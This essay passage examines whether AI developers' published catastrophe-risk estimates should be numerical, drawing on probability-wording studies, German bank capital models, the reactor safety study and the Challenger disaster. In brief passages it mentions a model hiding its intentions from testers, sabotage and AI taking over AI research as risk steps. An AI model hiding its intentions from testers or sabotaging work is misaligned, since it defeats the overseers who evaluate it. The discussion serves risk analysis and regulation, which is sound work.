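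This is the most direct evidence on the critics' claim, and it goes against them. But the comparison may be flawed, because the percentages may not have meant the same to readers as the words they replaced. In the version that both groups of officials saw, harm to civilians was either "unlikely" or 35 percent likely. According to an older review of how people interpret such terms, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the study, "unlikely" usually means 16 percent. "Likely" means 69 percent and "very likely" 85, where the experiment used 65 and 80. By those readings, the words implied a 59 percent chance that the raid would find and free the hostages, while the numbers implied a 52 percent chance and twice the danger to civilians. The officials who saw numbers may have been more cautious partly because the raid described to them was worse. All the officials who read words also saw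 the seven terms in order on a scale, which might have helped them guess what was meant, but the scale had no numbers on it.

Numbers had a worse effect when the officials had to produce the estimates themselves. The larger group answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. The researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same coarse scale to compare them fairly. Officials who used percentages had error scores 14 percent worse on average because their estimates were more extreme, averaging 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. The gap was 6 to 11 percent when the researchers converted the words in other ways. The difference was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials.

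So giving precise numbers made the people who wrote them overconfident but, on this evidence, not the people who read them. For a reporting duty, the concern is therefore overconfidence at the company rather than at the regulator. An analyst who would otherwise have written "very unlikely" might write 1 percent when 5 percent was a better estimate. For a catastrophe, the more extreme estimate is nearly always the lower one, which makes the risk look smaller.

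### "Serious possibility"

Someone who wants to keep numbers out of safety reports has to show that words do better. Since at least 1951, intelligence agencies have worried that words don't convey odds clearly. That year, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

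Kent's solution was a table that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, so that "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted, and he gave up hope of having the table printed in every report. He couldn't answer one of their arguments, that many readers will take a general impression from a word however carefully the writer has defined it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate science for governments, later adopted a table of this kind, and its readers have behaved much as the poets predicted. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. The panel uses "very likely" for anything above 90 percent, but a quarter of the volunteers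 took it to mean less than 70 percent. "Very unlikely" should mean less than 10 percent, but when the sentence contained no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate was 33 percent.

That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. One of the three "very unlikely" sentences was a double negative, which the researchers had created by rewording the original, and people tend to have trouble understanding double negatives. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that "very unlikely" fits probabilities from 0 to 15 percent, based on how people read the phrase on its own. Still, an international study found the same general pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages, with readers interpreting extreme terms as closer to the middle. Fordham University reports that the vast majority in that study took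 "very likely" to mean around 70 percent.

If a company calls the risk of catastrophe "very low," meaning 0.1 percent, and readers take that to mean 5 percent, they will think the risk is 50 times greater than the company believes. Giving them the number instead would make them less worried. The critics who fear complacency might then be right, at least about very small probabilities, which the hostage experiment didn't include. The change would still be an improvement if 0.1 percent is about right, since the words had been worrying people needlessly. But if the company has underestimated the risk, the public would lose some protection that the vague wording had given it by accident.

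### What gets lost in rounding

Vague words did harm in 1961, or at least the people involved thought so. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) opened *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story, then measured how much information such phrases discard. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015, rounded each to the midpoint of the range that a verbal category would cover, and compared the error scores before and after.

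| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven official intelligence terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three (low, moderate, high) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two (probably, probably not) | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages look very large partly because their original errors were so small. Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when they use seven well-chosen words instead of numbers, which is a point in favour of words. They lose much more with only three levels, and the verbal ratings that AI developers publish are closer to three levels than to seven.

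The results for very low estimates, which matter most here, are mixed. When superforecasters gave an event a chance below about 14 percent, rounding their estimates to the middle of that range increased the error by 86 percent on average, so the differences between their small probabilities were informative. For all forecasters together, the same rounding increased the average error by only 3.4 percent and slightly reduced the median. Nobody knows which group a developer's analysts would resemble. The tournament's forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average and covered ordinary events whose outcomes could be checked.

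Even the official American terms for probability put everything from 1 to 5 percent into a single category, "remote", and have nothing below it. A one in a million chance of disaster and a 4 percent chance would both be called "remote". A regulator could write a scale for catastrophes in which "very low" meant between 0.01 and 0.1 percent a year. But a company using this scale would be giving a numerical estimate in the form of a range, so all the objections to numerical estimates would still apply.

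### Remedies

The simplest remedy, publishing a table of definitions, does little. Ho and colleagues found that even when readers could consult the IPCC's table as they read, their best guesses fell inside the intended range only 27 percent of the time in Britain and 25 percent in Australia. They then based new definitions on how American readers used the words, and these matched between 40 and 50 percent of the guesses. Some of that improvement comes from wider categories, which are easier to match. "Very likely," for example, began at 65 or 75 percent instead of 90. Agencies also choose different definitions. At the time of the study, "unlikely" meant 20 to 45 percent to American intelligence analysts and 15 to 20 percent to British ones.

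Printing the numbers next to the word works better. Readers in the 2009 experiment who saw the range beside "very unlikely" each time gave a median reading of 17 percent instead of 33. Across all the terms, the share of readings outside the intended range fell from 53 to 41 percent, which is a clear improvement for almost no effort but still leaves many readings wrong.

The same experiment also bears on whether ranges would prevent false precision. Budescu and colleagues gave some readers the panel's wide ranges and others narrower ones. Readers given the narrow version of "very likely" thought the true probability lay within a band of 11 points, compared with 23 for readers given the wide version. People evidently adjust their own uncertainty to the width of the range. This helps if the company's range is honest. If the range is too narrow, as ranges in risk analyses often are, readers will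 probably adopt the company's overconfidence along with its estimate.

Anchoring is harder to reduce. According to Englich's review, warning people about it in advance doesn't help, and neither does motivating them to be accurate. A Palo Alto University summary quotes a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, which concluded that a counter-demand from the defendant works "to some extent" but doesn't substantially weaken the effect of the first demand. An independent evaluator's estimate, filed next to the company's, might therefore offset only part of the influence of the company's estimate. It would probably help more if the official read it first.

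Training may help the people who write estimates. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved judgments of uncertainty in a study of 1,894 national security officials. In the forecasting tournament, people randomly assigned to an hour of training made more accurate forecasts and finer distinctions between probabilities. A regulator could easily require such training of anyone who signs a risk estimate.

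An official could also write down an estimate before reading the company's. None of the experiments described here tested this. Englich makes a related suggestion, that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke before the prosecutor. The official's first estimate could become an anchor too, but at least the company wouldn't have chosen it. If officials recorded a second estimate after reading the filing, the regulator could also see how much companies' numbers changed its staff's estimates, and whether a badly argued filing changed them as much as a good one.

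### Regulators as subjects

None of these studies tested officials who regulate AI. Friedman and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply outside national security, and they list regulation among the fields where researchers should try the same method. The results might differ for AI regulators. A regulator knows that the company wants a low number, whereas the officers had no reason to suspect the analysts in the hostage story. Regulators also work in teams over weeks, which could weaken an anchor's effect or let one person's reaction to it spread. The probabilities would also be far smaller than any in these experiments.

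A fairly small experiment could fill much of this gap. Officials would all read the same safety documents for an imaginary model, but a random half would see a company estimate of 0.01 percent and the rest would see 1 percent. Each official would then estimate the risk and decide whether to allow the release. If the company's estimate influenced officials as much as the anchor does in the average anchoring study, about 25 officials in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Other groups could see the words "very low" or a range instead of a single number, or record their own estimate before seeing the company's.

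The experiment would also need a group who knew that their number was randomly generated. Officials should move somewhat towards a developer's estimate but not at all towards a random number. If they moved equally far towards both, the regulator would know that its staff were reacting to the number itself and not to anything the company knew.

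## Whether numbers are easier to manipulate than words

A developer that expects officials to lean towards its estimate has a reason to make it low. It can often do so without lying, because many of the choices behind a risk estimate have several defensible answers. If the developer always picks the answer that lowers the estimate, the result can be far below a neutral analyst's. Honest analysts also disagree by large factors, so a low figure alone does not prove that the developer meant to understate the risk.

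Koessler and colleagues count the possibility of manipulating risk estimates among the main arguments against risk thresholds. A limit chosen in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but the company also knows what figure it needs. Because estimating AI risk involves so much uncertainty and judgement, companies can arrive at the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

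### Lowering an estimate without a false statement

The simplest way to manipulate a risk estimate is to make it cover less. Suppose the law allows 0.02 attacks a year for each scenario, and a company's model would lead to 0.025 biological attacks a year. If the company treats organised groups (0.015) and lone attackers (0.010) as separate scenarios, both fall within the limit, although the total risk is the same. Regulators can prevent this by making limits stricter as scenarios get narrower. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The industry later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total as before.

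A short period has a similar effect. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. An attack that began with a model's help this year could therefore fall outside the estimate. A company may also leave out indirect harm, or report the added risk as a percentage of a large existing one. As they note, a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

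Choosing friendly experts can move an estimate much further. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 percent or more. If a company picked five such experts at random and reported their median answer, there would be about a 10 percent chance of getting 0.25 percent or less. If it commissioned seven such panels and filed only the lowest result, the chance would be 53 percent. A company could also avoid relying on chance by choosing experts whose published work suggests they would give low estimates. The law could require companies to disclose every panel they consulted, or let the regulator choose the experts.

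Assuming independence is harder to spot. The invented safety case for a pathogen reached 0.01 attacks a year by multiplying 200 attackers by the rates at which they get round the safeguards (5 percent), succeed in the laboratory (1 percent) and escape monitoring (10 percent). But people who can get round the safeguards are probably more capable than the average novice. If they succeeded in the laboratory 10 percent of the time and escaped monitoring half the time, the estimate would be

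200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 attacks a year,

which is fifty times higher. The company's three measurements could all be accurate. It would have measured the second rate on ordinary novices and the third on its own colleagues, then multiplied them as if they applied to the people who had beaten the safeguards.

### Adding steps

The last method is to split the path to harm into more steps, which can easily look like extra care. Suppose six things have to happen before a model causes a catastrophe. If the company gives each a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If it gives each a 40 percent chance, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. If an analyst then adds four more things that have to happen and gives each a 70 percent chance, either estimate falls to about a quarter of its value, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24.

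| Chance of each of the first six steps | Six steps | With four more steps at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.38% |
| 40% | 0.41% | 0.10% |

The highest figure in the table is 16 times the lowest. Yet few people could say whether a step like "the model hides its intentions from testers" has a 40 or a 50 percent chance, and an official might well be more impressed by an estimate with ten steps than by one with six.

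This can happen to people with no wish to mislead. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president, gave each a 50 percent chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning. When Yudkowsky criticized this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win. The gap between 25 and 74 percent suggests that Silver hadn't considered how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to pass four stages. It is better evidence against the forecast than Trump's win, since a single surprise doesn't prove that 2 percent was unreasonable.

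The mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. The correct formula for three steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, splitting a step into smaller ones is legitimate and doesn't change the answer. A step with a 50 percent chance can become two steps with a 71 percent chance each, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. An analyst who instead gives each of the two steps 60 percent has cut the total by 28 percent without learning anything.

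Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps happened, even when they know they should. They tend to choose middling probabilities, and they don't revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine a surprising event. High conditional probabilities also sound overconfident, but a total of 20 percent requires an average of about 76 percent per step for six steps, or about 85 percent for ten. An analyst with a reason to doubt the danger will also be tempted to list more steps.

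Several people who commented on the essay objected to calling this a fallacy, since the label makes it easy to dismiss any argument that has stages. One who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The objection is fair, and SaferAI could not have built its models of cyberattacks without stages. A regulator should check whether each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, and whether the analyst has allowed for other routes to the same harm. A campaigner can push an estimate up by listing many such routes. Twenty independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster, together give a 64 percent chance of disaster.

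### What Koessler and colleagues would do about it

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, with varied backgrounds and from outside the company. They also suggest having different assessors estimate different parts of a risk, which makes it hard for any one of them to aim for a particular total. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much a model helps someone come up with the idea, and others would cover acquiring the pathogen, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

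This remedy also splits the path into steps. If five assessors each answered 50 percent, the combined estimate would be about 3 percent, even if no one wanted it to be low. Each assessor would therefore need to assume that the attacker had completed the earlier steps. For example, the person judging the release should imagine an attacker who has already made and prepared the pathogen, because such an attacker probably has skills or help that most would-be attackers lack.

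Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious groups. As a further safeguard, a regulator could supply the number of attackers and attempts, so that companies have fewer inputs to choose. But checking the rest would still take a lot of effort and expertise, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own estimates.

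### Forecasters with the opposite bias

Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasts of AI risk to be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters also overlap with communities that worry about extinction. Because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind, people's initial beliefs have a lasting influence.

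They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an uncertain forecaster does better to answer near the top of their range. This argument is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. The average, about 0.5 percent, has the best expected score. It is half the top figure and about 50 times the bottom one, but a regulator would want it because it gives the correct expected harm.

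Their other reasons are plausible and don't conflict with Koessler and colleagues' account, because the two are about different people. A volunteer in a tournament loses nothing by answering 10 percent, but a developer that gave the same answer about its next model might be unable to sell it.

The questions also differ, because forecasters usually estimate the risk from all AI over decades, whereas a developer would report on its own models over a year or so. An employee could sincerely believe that AI has a 15 percent chance of ending civilization and still approve a filing that calls the risk from the current model very low, if they expected most of the danger to come from later models or other companies. A company may even benefit from a high estimate of the industry's long-term risk, because it makes the company's products sound powerful without restricting their sale.

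A legal duty would therefore assign the estimates to developers, who have a reason to err low. Officials who had learned to discount campaigners' figures would need to adjust developers' figures upward. To judge by how much, they would want evidence from an industry where companies already report their own risks.

### Banks that set their own capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. They usually prefer to hold less of it. Under international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A bank needed less capital if its estimates were lower.

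Supervisors approved these models for one group of loans at a time, over several years. During that period, a bank reported default estimates for all these loans, but only the estimates for approved groups affected how much capital it needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this delay as a natural experiment in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They searched the German central bank's records of large business loans from 2008 to 2012 for firms that had borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks with internal models. They could then compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default in the next year, where only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it needed.

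The estimates that counted were 22 to 29 percent lower. For a typical borrower, a difference of that size reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Totals for all the loans show the same pattern:

| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
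| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimates were too low every year when they affected how much capital the banks needed, but about right or slightly too high when they didn't. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

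Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud. When a loan moved to the new rules, banks didn't lower their estimate for the existing borrower. But by 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. The bias was larger when banks had more discretion. It was smaller for the few firms that had a credit rating from an outside agency, possibly because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's estimate.

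Banks' trading losses provide a quicker test, since they are known every day. Banks report a "value at risk", a daily loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, and a higher figure means a higher capital requirement. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often 16 large American, Canadian and European banks lost more than this figure between 2002 and 2013. These banks expected to do so on one trading day in 100, so with about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that reported accurately would average 0.63 breaches per quarter. The actual average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 in the years before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it.

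A market crash can push even an honest bank's losses above its reported risk figure, which counts as a breach, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank that started a quarter with one standard deviation less equity had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, an increase about twice the size of the overall average. Under some simplifying assumptions, this amounts to understating risk by about 20 percent. Riskier trading wouldn't explain the result, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher figure, and its losses should exceed that figure no more often.

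Weaker banks might have had models that failed at the worst time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a rule under which banks face extra scrutiny after five breaches in a year. A bank with few breaches has a reason to report cautiously and stay below five, while one that expects to reach five anyway has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks with up to three breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks with four to eight. Model quality is unlikely to drop sharply at exactly that point, so the jump looks strategic. But the higher group has only 24 observations, and a bank with a bad model would also tend to have many breaches in both periods.

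The banks may have done this by becoming more selective about which data they used, since their reported risk responded less to recent market swings when their equity was low. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova likewise found that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods. The effect of low equity was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks' figures were least informative when regulators most needed them. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity meant 4.35 more breaches.

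### Losses that nobody can count

Begley and colleagues could detect the bias because bank losses happen regularly and anyone with the records can count them. Suppose a bank's true chance of losing more than its reported figure is 3 percent a day rather than 1 percent. In a year of 250 trading days, it should have 7 or 8 such breaches, and there is an 87 percent chance that it has at least five, enough to bring extra scrutiny. By contrast, ten years without an AI catastrophe, like ten years without a biological attack in the earlier example, would hardly distinguish a yearly risk of 3 percent from one of 1 percent, and if the catastrophe did happen, it would be too late for a penalty.

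Banks skewed their figures even though supervisors approved their models and later data would reveal the bias within a year or so. Developers would face weaker checks and have much more room to skew theirs. The banks' bias was 22 to 29 percent, whereas estimates from teams that analysed the same ammonia plant with shared assumptions typically differed by a factor of 44. A developer could therefore understate its risk by a factor of ten and stay within the range of ordinary expert disagreement.

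However, the banks saved money whenever they lowered their estimates. Estimates that had no effect on capital showed no downward bias, even though the banks submitted them to the same supervisors. This may be the most useful finding for legislators, because it suggests that a duty to report would distort estimates less than a hard limit on risk. The comparison is imperfect because a bank's opinion of a mid-sized manufacturer isn't news. A developer's estimate of the chance of mass death would be, so the company would have a reason to lower it even without a legal limit. Confidential filing would remove much of that reason, but it would also prevent the public criticism that supporters want.

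Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules for banks, such as leverage ratios, which require a minimum amount of capital whatever the bank says about its risk. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably a capability threshold that triggers safeguards. A company couldn't avoid those safeguards by lowering its estimate of risk, though it might try to make its model look less capable in tests.

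### How far a word can stretch

Behn and colleagues could measure the bias in German banks' risk estimates only because the banks had filed numbers. If each bank had just called its borrowers "low risk", nobody could have calculated that the banks were understating the risk by 22 percent.

A verbal label can stay the same while the risk it describes rises. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by its models very low in October 2025 and February 2026. In a report from around April, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, disclosing the increase but keeping the label. If "very low" covers everything from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the risk could rise a thousandfold before the label had to change.

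Leaving something out of an assessment can make a rating in words too favourable, just as it can lower a number. Anthropic's February report didn't cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, and the company later discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this increased the risk in the real world, but says it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. It therefore went back and raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

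Anthropic published both the increase and the correction, so none of this suggests that it chose its words to look good. But a less candid company could have kept "very low" throughout, and critics would have struggled to prove it wrong. They could still have criticized the reasoning, as METR did when it concluded that the February report didn't adequately support "very low" for automated research.

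Words are, if anything, easier to manipulate than numbers. A company can quickly choose a flattering adjective, but a flattering number needs inputs, which specialists can dispute if the company has to disclose them. The critics are right that numbers become more tempting to manipulate when a rule depends on them, but the same would be true of words. If the law let companies release models rated "low" and held back those rated "moderate", companies would rate many more models "low" so that they could release them.

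### Would a mandate lower the figures?

If reported estimates fell after a law took effect, companies might be understating the risk, or they might have made their models safer, as the law intended. To tell these apart, a regulator could have independent teams estimate the same risks from the same evidence before and after the law took effect, without seeing the companies' estimates. If a developer's estimate fell from 0.03 to 0.015 attacks a year while the independent teams' median fell only from 0.03 to 0.028, better safeguards would probably not explain most of the drop in the developer's estimate.

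The method that Behn and colleagues used could be copied quite closely. Each developer would estimate the risk from every company's released models, including its own, over the same year. Five companies would produce five estimates of their own models' risk and twenty of their rivals'. Rivals have their own reasons to exaggerate, so a gap between the two sets of estimates at any one time would be hard to interpret. A gap that grew after estimates began to have legal consequences would be much better evidence of manipulation.

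Legislators could also introduce the consequences in stages. Companies might report on both cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start, with a limit only on cyber risk for the first two years. If cyber estimates then fell relative to the independent teams' figures and biological ones didn't, the limit would be the likely cause. A cluster of estimates just under the limit, such as 0.018 or 0.019 when the limit was 0.02, would also suggest that the limit was influencing the estimates.

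A regulator could also look for manipulation in the inputs it can check within a year. If a company predicted 20 of them, and each prediction was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that 15 or more were too low would be only 2 percent. One wrong assumption can bias many predictions in the same direction, so the regulator should compare the result with the independent teams' predictions of the same inputs.

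As the German banks' interest rates suggest, a regulator could also compare a developer's estimate with what the company does with its own money. A developer that reported a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 billion in damage would have an expected loss of $1 million a year. Insurance normally costs more than the expected loss, especially for rare disasters. But if the developer halved its reported risk after the law took effect and kept paying $10 million a year for the same cover, the regulator would have good reason to ask which figure the company believed.

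## Whether published risk numbers have been challenged and corrected

In 2021, Behn and colleagues published their findings about German bank loans from 2008 to 2012. Supporters of risk estimates hope for something quicker. They expect critics to challenge a developer's figure soon after it appears, and the developer to correct it while that can still help. The best-known disputes of this kind concern nuclear reactors and the space shuttle, and one about AI began this year.

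### A reactor study and its summary

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 to help it advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version after taking over as regulator. Analysts drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch wherever a safety system might work or fail, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the parts that could cause it. They then multiplied probabilities along the branches to get the estimate.

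Most people learned about the study from its executive summary and the NRC's press release. According to the release, someone living in the general vicinity of a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than non-nuclear human activities.

Critics had plenty of opportunity to object to the Reactor Safety Study, and the NRC received more than 1,800 pages of comments before it published the final version. Regulatory staff at the NRC's predecessor had checked the draft in 1974. Their director, Muntzing, wrote in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the draft was optimistic about some of the consequences of an accident, but he was in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. According to an NRC record of meetings with other agencies, the Environmental Protection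 Agency warned the NRC to control how people used the study and to document any misuse. The most thorough outside critique was probably the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977).

The NRC acted only after Morris Udall, the congressman who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to it about his misgivings over the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. They included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and an employee of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

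Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) spent a year on the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and could not tell whether the study they reviewed had set the probability of a core melt too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its margin of error, but they couldn't say by how much. They found that the data were often inadequate and that some of the statistical methods were wrong.

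The study had also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. If one fire can disable two pumps, for example, both are far more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. Lewis and colleagues found other errors that overstated the risk. The study did not account for staff improvising during an accident, as they did after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. Anyone who asked for the study would also get the critique. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare one design with another, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to check whether anyone had relied too heavily on the probabilities in past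 licensing decisions.

Critics challenged a prominent risk number, and the regulator disowned it. But the correction took more than three years. By then Congress had long since made the decision the study was meant to inform, extending the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975, two months after the final report.

The NRC did not have a better number either. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the risk was overstated or understated. EPRI disagreed, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had most likely overstated it.

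Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 to 500 reactor-years. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melted core in that time was about 2 percent, so the accident was some evidence against EPRI's view, though a single event isn't conclusive.

The Three Mile Island accident was stronger evidence about the sources of risk, which the argument over the total had left out. A valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed a good deal of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this. As at the ammonia plant, the ranking of dangers was probably more trustworthy than the probabilities, and the regulator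 had neglected the ranking.

The method remained in use after the figure was disowned. Lewis and colleagues called it sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although von Hippel doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had proved. The NRC later sponsored a new study of five plants, and in June 1989 it formed a special committee to review the draft. It considered this review critical to the study's credibility. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said that probabilistic methods should complement its engineering rules, so a plant can't drop one of the several independent barriers it must have against a release of radiation just because its owner has calculated that the risk is low.

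### What NASA did without numbers

NASA is the usual example of an organisation that stopped estimating risk numerically because it disliked a result. As the story goes, General Electric calculated in the 1960s that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely was below 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared that the figure could do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and stopped the risk calculations.

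NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* (2002) repeats this story from *The Space Shuttle*, a 1989 article by Bell and Esch in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article reports what former officials remembered from more than twenty years earlier. The story is plausible, and NASA's willingness to repeat something unflattering makes it more credible, but without the original calculation nobody can tell what General Electric assumed.

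If the figure was 5 percent, it was far too pessimistic about the spacecraft that eventually flew. Of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon, six landed and all seven returned. If each crew had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would be about one in ten million. Engineers who saw the calculation might have found the mistake, or the weak parts that made the estimate so low. For the shuttle, NASA instead relied mostly on lists of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, which did not show how likely each failure was.

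The second case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, is better documented, although people often tell it as if the risk estimates had been a warning. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated it. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, Feynman (1986) wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

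To illustrate the managers' attitude, Feynman quoted a NASA paper from February 1985. It argued that the record of uncrewed rockets didn't apply to the shuttle, because on a crewed vehicle the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

His evidence about the engineers is more limited. In a later memoir he describes asking three of them and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of its main engines. The engineers answered roughly one in 200 to one in 300. The manager first wrote that he couldn't quantify it, then under questioning gave one in 100,000. The exchange clearly shows how a request for numbers can expose a disagreement that verbal descriptions had hidden. But it involved only four people and took place after the Challenger accident, which the engines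 did not cause.

An earlier estimate did concern the right part, the booster. Cooke (1991) recounts in *Experts in Uncertainty* that a 1983 review for the US Air Force put the chance of a booster failure at roughly one in 35 per launch, based partly on the record of earlier rockets. NASA's managers rejected that figure and used their own judgement, which gave one in 100,000. The two figures differ by a factor of almost 3,000, and both existed more than two years before a booster failed, so at least the people who had read both could see the disagreement in time. The numbers made no difference because the Air Force's reviewers couldn't ground the shuttle and NASA didn't have to answer them.

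The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the rubber seals might not work in the cold. They had charts of damage from earlier flights, but no probability, and managers overruled them. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later analysed the same flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They put the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 13 percent or more at the forecast temperature of 31°F, and at about 2 percent at 60°F. Managers would have found an estimate like that hard to ignore, because they could easily have waited for a warmer day. But they might not have believed it, given how NASA had treated an earlier estimate of one in 35.

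### What METR could check

The closest equivalent in AI to the Lewis review is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic worries that AI could take over AI research and make progress too fast for anyone to control. METR has agreed with the company's verbal ratings of this risk but disputed more specific claims.

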